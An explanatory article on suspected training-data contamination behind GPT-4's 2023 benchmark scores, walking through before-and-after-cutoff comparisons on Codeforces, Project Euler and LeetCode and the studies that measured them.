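# Disputed GPT-4 Benchmark Results and Suspicions of Contamination in 2023

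## What did OpenAI report about GPT-4 in March 2023, and what did it withhold?

GPT-4 is a large language model, a program that takes in text (and, in this case, images) and produces text in reply. OpenAI released it on 14 March 2023, along with its scores on a long list of tests. On many exams written for people, it scored higher than most human test-takers. OpenAI did not release the text it had used to train the model, or describe that text in any detail. Within days, programmers and computer scientists outside the company suspected that the training text had included some of the test questions, and that GPT-4's scores therefore partly reflected recall. They could check this only indirectly because they did not have the training text, which would have been the best evidence.

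### How a language model learns, and how people test it

OpenAI trained GPT-4 in two stages. In pre-training, the model repeatedly adjusts its internal numbers to better predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-4*, described this collection as a mix of public data, such as internet text, and licensed data, including right and wrong solutions to math problems. After pre-training, a model can continue a text but may not respond to a question by answering it. To correct this, OpenAI has people judge the model's answers during post-training and tunes the model toward the kind they prefer. Ryan Lowe of OpenAI told Jeremy Kahn that post-training took about six months, as reported in *With GPT-4, OpenAI's chief scientist says the company has 'a recipe for producing magic'* (2023).

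Almost all of GPT-4's exam ability came from pre-training. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives the model's average score on the multiple-choice parts of its exams as 73.7% before post-training and 74.0% after. So the dispute over test questions in the training data is mostly about the pre-training text.

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks used to score and compare models. It measures ability only if the questions are new to the model, because a model that has already seen them may be recalling the answers. In *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call this the cardinal rule of machine learning: don't test on your training data. The rule is hard to follow when the training data is a large part of the web. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) describes how quickly people copy new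 benchmarks into code repositories, discussion forums and derivative datasets. A developer who removes the original may well miss the copies.

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers, or near-copies of them, in a model's training data. Cheng, Chang and Wu (2025), in *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models*, note that researchers have not agreed on a definition, and that some count even a reworded or translated question. There is good reason to include near-copies, because in experiments that *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) reviews, altered or partly masked test items raised scores almost as much as clean training material from the same field.

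Memorization is a model's ability to reproduce, wholly or partly, specific material from its training. It differs from contamination, which is the presence of test material in the training data, and a model trained on contaminated data does not always memorize the test. According to the research collected in *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?* (2024), verbatim recall generally takes repeated exposure to the same passage, and larger models are better at it. Models also forget. For *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), researchers planted benchmark questions in a model's training data. The benefit to the score grew with the number of repetitions and faded as training went on, although for questions planted 144 times it was still statistically detectable after a long stretch of further training.

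A model that has stored a test question may not score higher because of it. Researchers call it "exploitation" when a model does use stored test items to raise its score. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) describes earlier experiments that found more exploitation in larger models and with more repetitions of the test items. Finding a test question in GPT-4's training data would therefore be a reason to check the score, but would not by itself show that the score was too high.

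### The scores

The main results are below, with those of GPT-3.5, the model before it. Percentiles compare the model with human test-takers.

| Test | What it is | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam | Licensing exam for lawyers in much of the US | 298/400 (about 90th percentile) | 213/400 (about 10th) |
| LSAT | Admission test for US law schools | 163 (about 88th percentile) | 149 (about 40th) |
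| Codeforces rating | Standing in online programming contests | 392 (below 5th percentile) | 260 (below 5th) |
| LeetCode, easy | Practice problems for programming job interviews | 31/41 | 12/41 |
| LeetCode, medium | The same, harder | 21/80 | 8/80 |
| LeetCode, hard | The same, hardest | 3/45 | 0/45 |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions in 57 academic and professional subjects | 86.4% | 70.0% |
| HumanEval | Short programs to write in the language Python | 67.0% | 48.1% |
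| GSM-8K | Grade-school math problems | 92.0% | 57.1% |

The highest possible LSAT score is 180 and the median is 152, according to Futurism's *GPT Foresight*. The bar exam result got the most attention. OpenAI displayed the percentile prominently, and Eric Martínez later disputed it in *Re-Evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance*.

GPT-4's full list of exam results was more uneven than the headlines suggested. It scored in the top 1% on the 2020 semifinal of the US biology olympiad and got the highest mark, 5, on AP exams (university-level courses for US high-school students) in subjects including art history and statistics. It got a 2 on both AP English exams. On the AMC 10, a math contest for students up to tenth grade, it scored 30 out of 150, which was below GPT-3.5's score and between the 6th and 12th percentiles.

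Most of the exam questions came from public sources. OpenAI used the latest official past papers it could find or bought 2022–2023 editions of practice material. Collaborators at the legal technology company Casetext and at Stanford's CodeX center ran the bar exam. OpenAI said it had done no training specifically for the exams, but acknowledged that a minority of the problems had appeared in GPT-4's training data. For each exam, it therefore computed a second score without those problems and said it reported the lower of the two.

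OpenAI also admitted to two other cases in which benchmark material entered the training data. It deliberately mixed part of the training sets of GSM-8K and MATH, another set of math problems, into the pre-training text to improve the model's mathematical reasoning. It advised readers to treat the 92.0% on GSM-8K as falling between a score achieved without specific preparation and one achieved with it. Portions of BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks for language models, were accidentally included in the training data, and OpenAI dropped that benchmark from its results when it noticed.

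GPT-4's Codeforces rating of 392 was very low compared with its other results. OpenAI ran GPT-4 on 10 recent contests of roughly six problems each and allowed 10 attempts per problem. It simulated each contest 100 times, calculated the rating at which a contestant who kept performing that way would settle, and averaged the results. GPT-4 solved nothing in about half of the simulations, which counted as a rating of 0 and lowered the average. Its best rating in a single contest was about 1300. On launch day, a Codeforces user called hxu10 (2023) pointed out that Codeforces was the only test on OpenAI's list where GPT-4 landed below the 5th percentile, and that even a beginner could beat it.

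### What OpenAI kept to itself

OpenAI disclosed little about how it made GPT-4 beyond the two training stages and the broad type of model. It said that its technical report would not cover the model's size or the rest of its design, the machines and computing power behind it, how the company had assembled the training data, or the training method. It cited the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large models as its reasons.

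Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told Kahn that the company kept details of GPT-4 secret primarily because "it is simply a competitive environment" and it did not want rivals to copy its work quickly. In James Vincent's interview for The Verge, *OpenAI co-founder on company's past approach to openly sharing research*, Sutskever called safety "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side". He expected that to change as models became powerful enough to do serious harm. Vincent also asked whether OpenAI was keeping the training data secret for fear of copyright suits. Sutskever answered that "training data is technology" and that the company withheld it for much the same reason as it withheld the model's size. He did not reply when Vincent asked whether OpenAI could rule out pirated material in the data.

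OpenAI promised to share further technical details with additional third parties, who would advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness. Vincent also reported that some academic and research institutions had access to OpenAI's systems, but access to a model does not include access to its training text. Competition and safety are much better reasons for withholding how GPT-4 was built than for withholding whether a particular exam question was in its training data. OpenAI could in principle have let an outsider search the dataset for test questions without publishing it.

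OpenAI disclosed that the vast majority of GPT-4's pre-training data ends in September 2021, the model's training cutoff. A footnote adds that both the pre-training and the post-training data contain "a small amount of more recent data". OpenAI did not specify how much or what kind. A question first published in 2022 is therefore very probably new to GPT-4, but nobody outside the company can be certain.

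### Why Codeforces allowed an outside check

Codeforces is a website that holds programming contests, usually several a month. Under the default rules that its founder, Mike Mirzayanov, posted in the site's early years, a round lasts two hours and has five problems, which contestants first see when the round starts. A solution is a complete program, which the site runs on a small number of test cases, called pretests, during the round and on a larger main set afterwards. The program has to print the right answer to every test within fixed time and memory limits, so code that only looks plausible, or handles only the examples in the problem statement, fails.

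After the round, the problem goes into a public archive where anyone can practice on it. Contestants' programs become visible, and the organizers usually publish an editorial explaining the intended solution. A few weeks later, a popular problem may have thousands of correct solutions online, on Codeforces and elsewhere, and this repetition makes memorization likely.

Each problem also gets a difficulty rating, on the same scale as the contestants' own ratings. The range is 800 to 3500, as a user called Remosk describes it. The scale works like the one in chess. A contestant with rating r has a chance of roughly

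1 / (1 + 10^((d − r)/400))

of solving a problem of difficulty d during a contest. When the two numbers are equal the chance is one half, and for a problem 400 points below the contestant's rating it is about 91%. A contestant who really stood at 392 would have about a 9% chance on a problem rated 800, the easiest kind on the site. One shouldn't lean on that figure too hard, since GPT-4's 392 averages a few decent contests with many zeros, but it gives an idea of how badly the model did on recent problems.

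The dates and difficulty ratings make it possible to test for contamination without access to the training data, by comparing GPT-4's pass rate (the share of problems solved) on equally difficult problems from before and after September 2021. Its training data could have included the older problems and their solutions, but was very unlikely to include the newer ones. If GPT-4 works out its answers, its pass rate should be about the same in both groups. If it recalls solutions, the pass rate should drop sharply at the cutoff, though other changes over the same period could also cause a drop. The small amount of later data that OpenAI mentioned would, if anything, raise the pass rate on newer problems and make the gap look smaller.

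This concern doesn't apply to OpenAI's own Codeforces rating because the company used recent contests, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge. OpenAI has continued this practice since. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) tested only on contests held after the training cutoff, then also checked whether the problems appeared in the training data by searching for similar content.

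Most of the other exams' questions cannot be reliably dated. A practice book with "2022–2023" on the cover may contain questions that have circulated for years in earlier editions or on study sites. Some of OpenAI's material did have firm dates, including the 2022 AMC contests and the 2022 free-response questions for the AP exams. But these sets are small. An AMC paper has 25 questions, and the free-response part of an AP exam often has three to six. An outsider would also need older papers of equal difficulty for comparison. Narayanan and Kapoor knew of no clean way to separate the non-coding benchmarks by date, and they thought it unlikely that OpenAI had avoided contamination in them.

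For those exams, readers had to rely on OpenAI's own check. OpenAI searched the pre-training text for pieces of the test questions, compared GPT-4's scores with and without the flagged questions, and concluded that "contamination overall has very little effect on the reported results."

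## How did GPT-4 do on Codeforces problems from before and after its training cutoff?

The first outside evidence against that conclusion came from Horace He, a machine-learning engineer who had helped build APPS, a 2021 coding benchmark that draws partly on Codeforces. In a March 2023 Twitter thread, he reported trying GPT-4 on some of the easiest problems on the site. It solved all 10 from before 2021 and none of the 10 recent ones, which he wrote "strongly points to contamination", at least on Codeforces.

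### What ten against zero can show

Luck is a poor explanation for this split, even with only twenty problems. GPT-4 solved all ten of the older problems and none of the ten newer ones. If the two groups were equally hard and a problem's age made no difference to GPT-4, it would have been equally likely to solve any ten of the twenty. There are C(20,10) = 184,756 ways to pick ten problems from twenty, and only one of them consists of all the older problems, so the chance of this result would be about 1 in 185,000. Even if Horace He had run a hundred such comparisons and posted only the most striking one, the chance would be about 1 in 1,850.

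GPT-4's pass rates on the old and new easy problems almost certainly differed, but twenty problems are too few to show precisely by how much. If its true pass rate on the new problems was p, the chance of ten failures in a row was (1 − p)^10, which falls below 5% only when p is above about 26%. Similarly, ten successes in a row on the old problems are compatible with a true rate as low as 74%. The results are therefore consistent with GPT-4 solving about three quarters of the old easy problems and a quarter of the new ones. That gap is still almost 50 points, but it would mean that GPT-4 could solve some new problems.

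Some direct evidence suggests that GPT-4's success rate on new problems was above zero. In April 2023, the Codeforces user cf_chat_gpt (2023) described in *GPT-4 Rating* entering live contests with programs written entirely by OpenAI's models. The first three contests used GPT-4's predecessors, and the later ones used GPT-4. Over nine rated contests, the account got six programs accepted, four of them in two Division 4 contests, the easiest kind on the site. Another nine programs passed the pretests but exceeded the time limit on the full set of tests. The account's rating peaked at 797. This test was more generous than a single attempt because cf_chat_gpt asked for four or five retries per problem on average and passed compiler errors and wrong outputs back to the model. Still, nobody had published solutions to these problems when the contests began.

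Horace He's comparison had another weakness. The old problems predated the new ones by many months, and possibly many years. Problem-setters' habits change over time, and their idea of an easy problem may change too.

### Narrowing the break to one week

In *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*, Narayanan and Kapoor describe giving GPT-4 easy Codeforces problems from different times in 2021. It regularly solved those from before 5 September but solved none from after 12 September.

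Narayanan and Kapoor published no counts, so nobody can repeat the 1-in-185,000 calculation for their test, and "regularly" could cover a fairly wide range of pass rates. Their test does add evidence about timing. Codeforces problems might get harder over several years, but it would be odd for them to become much harder in one particular week, especially one in the month that OpenAI had named as GPT-4's training cutoff. They took the result as strong evidence that GPT-4 could memorize solutions, or at least enough of a solution to fill in the parts it couldn't recall.

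Narayanan and Kapoor also prompted GPT-4 with only the title of a Codeforces problem. Its response included a link to the exact contest in which the problem had appeared, along with a round number that was off by one. GPT-4 had no internet access, and a contest's web address contains an arbitrary number that can't be worked out from the problem's title. They concluded that memorization was the only explanation, which seems right for the link.

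The demonstration shows that the training data included pages connecting problem titles to contest addresses, and that GPT-4 retained at least some of those connections. It also makes it more plausible that the data included solutions, because people often post the title, link and code together. But it doesn't show that GPT-4 was reciting code when it solved the older problems.

### A website where the answer is a number

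In a 2023 blog post, *GPT-4 memorizes Project Euler numerical solutions*, Chris Cundy reported that GPT-4 had memorized answers from a second website. Project Euler has published mathematical puzzles since 2001. Each has a single answer, usually a number, which people usually find by writing and running a program.

Project Euler is in one way a better test for memorization than Codeforces. Codeforces problems require a program, which the model might write by reasoning, recall or a mixture of the two. On Project Euler, an experimenter can ask for just the numerical answer. A model that can't run code has no practical way to calculate most of these answers, although a few early puzzles can be done on paper, such as the first, which asks for the sum of all the multiples of 3 or 5 below 1000. If the model correctly answers a puzzle that needs millions of steps of computation, it probably memorized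 the answer from a web page that lists the solutions.

Codeforces doesn't publish official solutions, but users post their own. One public collection on GitHub, a code-sharing website, was complete enough for later researchers to use as their answer key.

### Eight thousand problems

Roberts, Thakur and colleagues (2024) built directly on Horace He's and Cundy's informal tests in *To the Cutoff... and Beyond?*, which treated the training cutoff as a natural experiment. In an ordinary experiment on contamination, researchers train a model on part of a test and compare its scores on that part and the rest. Nobody outside OpenAI could do that with GPT-4, but the cutoff had already divided the Codeforces archive into problems that were probably in the model's training data and problems that probably weren't.

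The researchers collected Codeforces problems from 2010 to June 2023. They dropped problems that lacked an English version or usable test cases, or that required live interaction with the site's server. That left 6,693 problems from before the cutoff and 1,378 from after it. They asked the March 2023 version of GPT-4 for one program per problem, ran each program, and recorded the share of test cases it passed.

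GPT-4 passed 37% of test cases on the older problems and 16% on the newer ones. GPT-3.5, which had the same cutoff, passed 27% and 13%.

These figures count test cases, so they are not comparable with Horace He's ten and zero. Codeforces gives no credit for a program that fails any test, but by this measure even a very poor program could score substantially. The examples that Roberts and colleagues print include a program that passed a third of the tests for a post-cutoff problem rated 3200, far beyond GPT-4's level, and another that passed 37.5% of the tests for a problem rated 2700. The researchers also had to leave out test cases that the site displays only in abridged form, which are the long inputs that slow programs tend to fail. GPT-4 therefore probably solved well under 16% of the newer problems outright.

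### The regression, and what an odds ratio of 1.044 means

Besides looking for a drop in GPT-4's average performance, Roberts and colleagues tested whether it did better on problems that appear more often on the web. If GPT-4 had memorized solutions, it should do better on older problems that had been copied many times. The number of copies should make no difference for newer problems, because those copies didn't exist when OpenAI collected the training data. If much-copied problems were instead easier in some way that the difficulty rating misses, GPT-4 should do better on them whether they came out before or after the cutoff.

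As a stand-in for copies in the training data, they searched the public GitHub repositories that mention Codeforces and counted how often each problem's name or number turned up. They called this count "GitHub presence". Then they fitted a regression, an equation that estimates how much each factor matters while holding the other fixed. With p as the chance of passing a test case, it has the form

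ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b · ln(difficulty) + c · ln(GitHub presence)

with separate values of a, b and c before and after the cutoff. The quantity p / (1 − p) is the odds of passing. If the chance is 37%, the odds are 0.37/0.63, or about 0.59. Raising e to the power c gives the odds ratio, the factor by which the odds grow when the logarithm of GitHub presence goes up by one, which means about 2.7 times as many mentions. An odds ratio of exactly 1 means that mentions make no difference.

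| Model | Odds ratio for GitHub presence, before cutoff (95% interval) | After cutoff (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.044 (1.038 to 1.050) | 1.000 (0.986 to 1.014) |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.023 (1.017 to 1.030) | 1.014 (0.998 to 1.030) |
| Code Bison (Google) | 1.033 (1.027 to 1.040) | 1.023 (0.978 to 1.071) |

The GPT-4 row shows the pattern contamination would produce, with a positive association before the cutoff and none after it. An earlier version of the study, *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* (2023), found nearly the same result, an odds ratio of 1.045 on 6,738 older problems. It also described GPT-3.5 as likely contaminated, but the 2024 version makes that claim only for GPT-4, the only model whose two intervals don't overlap. For Code Bison, the researchers assumed a cutoff of February 2023, which left only 217 newer problems and an interval too wide to support a conclusion.

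GitHub presence accounts for only a small part of the 21-point drop in GPT-4's pass rate at the cutoff. With an odds ratio of 1.044, a hundredfold increase in a problem's GitHub mentions goes with a rise in the odds of passing a test by a factor of about 1.22. For a problem on which GPT-4 passes 37% of the tests, that would bring the pass rate to roughly 42%, a gain of less than five points.

That is only weak evidence against contamination, because GitHub mentions are a crude measure of how often a solution appeared in the training data. The researchers counted the mentions in July 2023, almost two years after the cutoff, so the count includes many copies that can't have been in the training data. It also leaves out any repository that contains a solution without naming the problem. And once a solution appears often enough for a model to memorize it, further copies may add little. The GitHub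 result is useful evidence of contamination but a much weaker measure of how much GPT-4 had memorized.

The intervals in the table also look more precise than they should. This kind of regression treats test cases as independent, but a correct program passes all of a problem's tests and a badly wrong one may fail nearly all of them. A problem with hundreds of tests therefore counts as far more evidence than it is. The pattern held when the researchers analyzed the hidden tests and the sample tests printed in the problem statement separately. GPT-4's odds ratio was 1.044 before the cutoff and 0.997 after it on the hidden tests, and 1.043 before and 0.998 after on the sample tests, although the two intervals for the sample tests overlap.

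The same equation helps reconcile this study with Horace He's result. For a problem rated 800, the easiest rating on the site, GPT-4's fitted share of passed tests is about three quarters before the cutoff and a little under half after it. Codeforces accepts a submission only if it passes every test, so a model could pass nearly half the tests on new problems and still solve none out of ten.

Roberts and colleagues also ran something like Narayanan and Kapoor's title test in reverse, giving GPT-4 a problem's number, asking for its title, and scoring the words. A problem's presence on GitHub made no difference to the score, either before or after the cutoff. Their coefficients imply that GPT-4 got roughly a quarter of the title words right for a problem of middling difficulty, and nearly as many for newer problems as for older ones. GPT-4 can hardly have memorized titles that didn't exist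 yet, so many of the correct words were presumably guesses. The test therefore seems too crude to provide much evidence for or against memorization.

The results on Project Euler were starker. The researchers tested 765 puzzles from before the cutoff and 72 from after it, asking only for the answer and not for a program. Neither GPT-4 nor GPT-3.5 solved any of the newer puzzles. With 72 failures, the 95% upper bound on the true pass rate is about 4%, compared with 26% for the ten problems Horace He tried.

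On the older puzzles, GPT-4's odds ratio for GitHub presence was 1.476, meaning that the odds of a right answer were about six times higher for a puzzle with a hundred times as many mentions. This is a far stronger association than on Codeforces. The interval is wide (1.127 to 1.947), but each puzzle counts only once here, so the coin-toss problem doesn't arise. GPT-4 solved none of the puzzles from after the cutoff, so the association can't be measured for them. In the slides for their conference talk, Roberts and colleagues rely instead on the fact that GPT-4 got any answers right at all, which made them fairly sure it had memorized them.

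### The drop at each level of difficulty

In *Competition-Level Problems are Effective LLM Evaluators* (2023), Huang, Lin and colleagues gave GPT-4 Codeforces problems without worked examples and compared the results by release date and difficulty. They found that its performance fell steeply on problems released after September 2021, at every level of difficulty. Most of the archive was too hard for GPT-4 at any date, so an average over all the problems hides much of this decline.

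If Codeforces had published fewer easy problems after September 2021, GPT-4's overall pass rate would have fallen even if the model did as well as before on each kind of problem. Comparing pass rates within each difficulty level removes most of that effect, provided that the site's ratings mean the same thing in both periods.

### Why the drop leaves OpenAI's own rating standing

None of this undermines OpenAI's published Codeforces rating of 392, which came from recent contests whose problems GPT-4 had very probably not seen. The rating is also consistent with outsiders' results on new problems. If OpenAI had run the same simulation on contests from 2019 or 2020, the rating would probably have been misleadingly high.

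The drop cast doubt on the scores where OpenAI had no such protection. Most of the exams came from publicly available papers, and HumanEval, the set of Python tasks, had been online since the summer of 2021. After March 2023, readers knew that on at least one kind of test, GPT-4 could perform like a competent beginner on old questions and fail nearly all new ones of the same difficulty.

The gap on exams such as the bar exam and the LSAT could have been much smaller than the gap on Codeforces, or close to zero. A typical exam question is unlikely to appear online as often as the solutions to a popular Codeforces problem, and a model that recalls nothing about a multiple-choice question can still use the answer choices. For most of the exams, the only direct evidence was OpenAI's own substring match, which Narayanan and Kapoor considered brittle.

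## Does the drop on newer problems prove that GPT-4 had memorized the old ones?

The drop on newer Codeforces problems comes close to proving that GPT-4 had memorized the older ones, if "memorized" includes partial recall. The drop is hard to explain unless GPT-4 benefited from having seen the older problems in training. It is much weaker evidence that the model was reproducing complete solutions it had stored. GPT-4 could also solve some problems that it had almost certainly never seen.

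### What training could have left behind

Training on old problems could have helped GPT-4 in at least three ways, which would leave different traces in the results.

The crudest form of memorization is exact recall, where the model reproduces a solution to the same problem it is given. Success would then depend mainly on how often that solution appeared in the training data, and less on how hard people find the problem. The model's programs would closely resemble published ones. Exact recall doesn't help with new problems, so the pass rate should fall abruptly at the training cutoff.

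A model may also recall the solution to a near-duplicate, such as the same puzzle with a different story, and adapt it. This would help with new problems whenever the setter had reused an old idea, knowingly or not. The pass rate would still fall on problems published after the training cutoff, but it would fall less on sites where problems are often reused than on sites where most problems are original.

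The last possibility is that GPT-4 was familiar with a common type of problem. A model that has read thousands of programs using a standard technique may recognize when a new problem calls for it. Human contestants train the same way, and this is considered fair. Familiarity alone should not cause a sudden drop in performance on problems published after September 2021, because the standard techniques didn't change that month.

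### Were the newer problems harder?

The drop could also occur because newer problems are harder than older ones with the same rating. Codeforces rates a problem's difficulty by how contestants performed on it. If contestants improve over the years, a problem rated 800 in 2023 is harder than one rated 800 in 2015, and a model of fixed ability will solve fewer of the newer ones.

One way to check is to give the same problems to a model with a different cutoff. Huang, Lin and colleagues did so in *Competition-Level Problems are Effective LLM Evaluators*, comparing GPT-4 with DeepSeek-Coder, a code-writing model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. They judged that DeepSeek-Coder had probably seen few problems from after March 2023, so September 2021 should have had no special significance for it. These are the pass rates on easy problems, meaning those rated 800 to 1100:

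| Date of problems | GPT-4 | DeepSeek-Coder |
|---|---|---|
| January 2020 to September 2021 | 73.2% | 22.7% |
| September 2021 to October 2023 | 11.5% | 12.5% |

DeepSeek-Coder's pass rate fell by almost half, which suggests that the newer problems were somewhat harder. If GPT-4's pass rate had fallen in the same proportion, it would have been about 40%. If GPT-4's odds of solving a problem had fallen in the same proportion as DeepSeek-Coder's odds, its pass rate would have been about 57%. Its actual pass rate was 11.5%. On this comparison, harder problems explain roughly a quarter to a half of GPT-4's 62-point drop.

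That estimate is rough because DeepSeek-Coder was probably trained on many of the problems from September 2021 to March 2023, which would have raised its later pass rate and hidden part of any increase in difficulty.

GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4 with training data up to April 2023, allows a better comparison. Huang and colleagues found that it did slightly worse than GPT-4 on easy problems from before September 2021, GPT-4's cutoff, and better on problems from between the two cutoffs. Both models did badly on problems from after April 2023, with GPT-4 Turbo slightly ahead. Because both were tested on the same problems, difficulty and wording can't explain GPT-4 Turbo's advantage in the middle period. Greater skill could, but a more skilled model should also have been clearly ahead on the oldest and newest problems. Exposure to the problems in training explains all three results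 more easily.

Human results on LeetCode, a site with practice problems for job interviews, help check whether the newer problems were simply harder. In *Unmasking the giant*, Arefin, Heya and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4 on 723 LeetCode problems and recorded what share of human submissions to each one had passed. GPT-4's pass rate was 66.8% on algorithm problems from before the cutoff and 23.1% on those from after it, while the human rate fell from 49.4% to 44.0%. People can look up answers to old problems too, so even that small decline may overstate how much harder the problems had become.

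More recently, problem setters may have made problems harder for AI on purpose. In *LiveCodeBench Pro* (2025), three newer models' Codeforces ratings fell sharply on the latest contests, with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro losing nearly 600 points in a few rounds. The researchers suggest that setters had started to exploit the models' weaknesses to discourage contestants from cheating. This can't explain a drop that began in September 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out, but it could have made some of the 2023 problems harder for GPT-4.

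### Changes in wording and tests

Codeforces problems have also changed in form. Huang and colleagues reprint an older problem in which the program reads two numbers and prints the name of one of two players. They also reprint a 2023 problem in which a single test can contain up to 2,000 cases, and the program has to get every one right. A program that guesses between two answers has an even chance of passing a test in the first format and almost no chance in the second.

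GPT-4's errors fit a change of this kind. The first test for a problem usually contains the example from the problem statement. Among GPT-4's rejected programs, the share that failed this test rose from 49% for problems from 2010 to 77% for 2020 and 91% for 2022.

The tests that Roberts and colleagues collected also differed between older and newer problems. In the 2023 version of their study, the median sample test had 18 characters of input for problems from before the cutoff and 38 for problems from after it. They had hidden tests for 92% of the older problems but only 59% of the newer ones, perhaps because Codeforces abridges long inputs and they left out abridged tests. They measured the share of test cases passed, so some of the drop could come from the different mix of tests.

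Changes in the tests are still a poor explanation for the whole drop. Huang and colleagues also found a steep drop, even though they submitted GPT-4's programs to Codeforces itself and so weren't limited to the tests that the site displays in full. A gradual change in format should also produce a gradual decline. GPT-4 solved 81% of the easy problems from October 2010 to September 2021, and 73% of those from the last 21 months of that period. Drift in difficulty or format could easily explain that eight-point difference, but the pass rate then fell to 12% on newer problems.

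One experiment gives no sign that the wording of newer problems was GPT-4's main obstacle. Huang and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite each new problem in simpler terms before solving it, and its pass rate on easy problems went from 11.5% to 11.1%. Because GPT-4 did the rewriting itself, it could have carried a misreading into the simpler version.

Roberts and colleagues acknowledge that an unmeasured factor could have influenced both GPT-4's exposure to problems and its performance on them. Such a factor would have had to change quickly, since Narayanan and Kapoor saw GPT-4's success on easy problems end within about a week. It would also have had to affect GPT-4 far more than DeepSeek-Coder, and it is hard to think of anything other than the training data that fits.

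### Signs of recall, and of something else

It is less clear what GPT-4 had retained from the old problems.

In Roberts and colleagues' regression, doubling a problem's difficulty rating, from 800 to 1600 for example, cut GPT-4's odds of passing a test by about 82% for problems from before the cutoff and 67% for those from after it. Difficulty should have mattered little for the older problems if GPT-4 had simply been looking up the answers. But the 82% figure is still compatible with recall, because harder problems tend to have longer solutions, which are harder to reproduce.

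The figure for newer problems is more informative because GPT-4 can hardly have memorized their solutions, yet it still did better on the easier ones, as people do. This suggests that it had some ability to solve problems it hadn't seen. However, the effect comes mostly from the hidden tests. On the sample tests alone, difficulty made no clear difference after the cutoff (odds ratio 0.83, 95% interval 0.62 to 1.12).

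Other results from Roberts and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's recall was patchy. The association between the number of copies of a problem on GitHub and GPT-4's pass rate was small. GPT-4 was no better at producing the titles of much-copied problems, and it was worse at producing their tags, labels such as "graphs" that Codeforces attaches to problems. Roberts and colleagues suggest that people rarely copy the tags along with the problem. Even so, a model that had stored whole problem pages should have done better on the titles of much-copied problems.

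Liu, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *No Need to Lift a Finger Anymore?*, looked directly for copying, but they studied GPT-3.5 on LeetCode problems. GPT-3.5 had the same training cutoff as GPT-4 and showed a similar drop, from 68% of its programs accepted on older problems to 20% on newer ones. The researchers sampled 25 problems from each group, had the model solve each in five programming languages, and compared every program with five published solutions.

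No program matched a published one exactly. Six programs, about 5% of the 125 for older problems, differed from a published solution only in variable names and similar details. That share is a minimum, because many LeetCode problems have far more than five published solutions. But GPT-3.5 was solving about two thirds of the older problems, so near-verbatim copying of the kind detectable this way explains only a small part of its success on them.

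In a different test, Arefin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 LeetCode problems without the examples or input limits. The models still solved some of the older problems, which might mean they recognized them. But a competent programmer can often guess the missing details, and the researchers accept that this test can't confirm memorization.

Huang and colleagues came closest to a controlled experiment, using two models other than GPT-4. They gave DeepSeek-Coder and Meta's CodeLlama extra training on about 7,000 contest problems from before 2017, with roughly ten solutions to each. Both models then did much better on easy Codeforces problems from before 2017 but no better on recent ones. Exposure to particular problems can therefore produce the same kind of gap that GPT-4 showed. The models evidently learned little about types of problem that they could apply to new ones, although both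 had already seen a great deal of code and may have had little left to learn from more of it.

The same researchers also tested whether seeing similar old problems helped GPT-4 solve new ones. For each easy post-cutoff problem, they found the three most similar problems in a pool of 1,048 older ones that GPT-4 had solved, and put those problems and their solutions in the prompt. GPT-4 solved 16.5% of the new problems with these examples and 16.2% without them. Both prompts told it to explain its algorithm first. Either new Codeforces problems rarely have useful near-duplicates among the old ones, or GPT-4 couldn't use the similarity. Either way, adapting near-duplicates can't have helped it much on new problems.

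### GPT-4 on problems it had not seen

Researchers at Microsoft published the main evidence on the other side in March 2023. Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues, in *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, tested an early version of GPT-4 on 100 LeetCode problems posted after 8 October 2022, more than a year after the cutoff. They reported these pass rates:

| Difficulty | GPT-4, one attempt | GPT-4, best of five attempts | Human contestants |
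|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 68.2% | 86.4% | 72.2% |
| Medium | 40.0% | 60.0% | 37.7% |
| Hard | 10.7% | 14.3% | 7.0% |
| All | 38.0% | 53.0% | 38.2% |

The human figures come from LeetCode's contests and exclude anyone who solved nothing, which makes GPT-4's near tie more impressive. OpenAI's LeetCode scores work out to 76% on easy problems, 26% on medium and 7% on hard, though it did not publish the problems' dates. GPT-4 did about as well overall on the new problems in the Microsoft test, so that test gives no sign that recall had inflated OpenAI's LeetCode scores.

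Critics replied that a question new to LeetCode can already be elsewhere on the internet. Arefin and colleagues say most LeetCode problems are inspired by, or taken directly from, interviews at large technology companies. A question that LeetCode first posted in late 2022 could have circulated among job applicants for years before that, and GPT-4 could have recalled a near-duplicate.

Recycled problems probably helped GPT-4 somewhat, but they can explain only so much. Liu and colleagues had two graduate students examine 142 pairs of old and new problems that LeetCode lists as similar, and they found no new problem that was an easy reformulation of an old one. They didn't check interview forums or other sites. Liu's and Arefin's groups also both found that models did worse on newer LeetCode problems. If most of those had been reworked old problems, the models should have done nearly as well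 on them.

GPT-4 solved only 12% of even the easy new Codeforces problems. The contrast with its LeetCode results is less strange than it looks, because "easy" means different things on the two sites. *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) collected problems from both and found that even those from Codeforces's two easiest contest divisions were harder than LeetCode's.

GPT-4 could solve some new Codeforces problems. Given ten tries at each problem, it solved at least one in about half of the contests OpenAI simulated. The other contests counted as zero in the average that produced its rating of 392, so the contests where it solved something must have averaged about 784.

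The live-contest account run by cf_chat_gpt performed similarly, with a peak rating of 797. The two ratings are this close partly by luck, since 784 is an average over the better half of the simulations and 797 is the account's peak. The account solved one problem in total across six contests in Division 2, which is for stronger contestants than Divisions 3 and 4.

When the user asked for a brute-force program, one that tries every possibility, GPT-4 usually wrote one that gave right answers but ran too slowly to pass, so it had understood a problem that nobody had published before. However, it often failed on the first and easiest problem of a Division 2 contest, typically because its logic missed a few special cases.

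### The same comparison with later models

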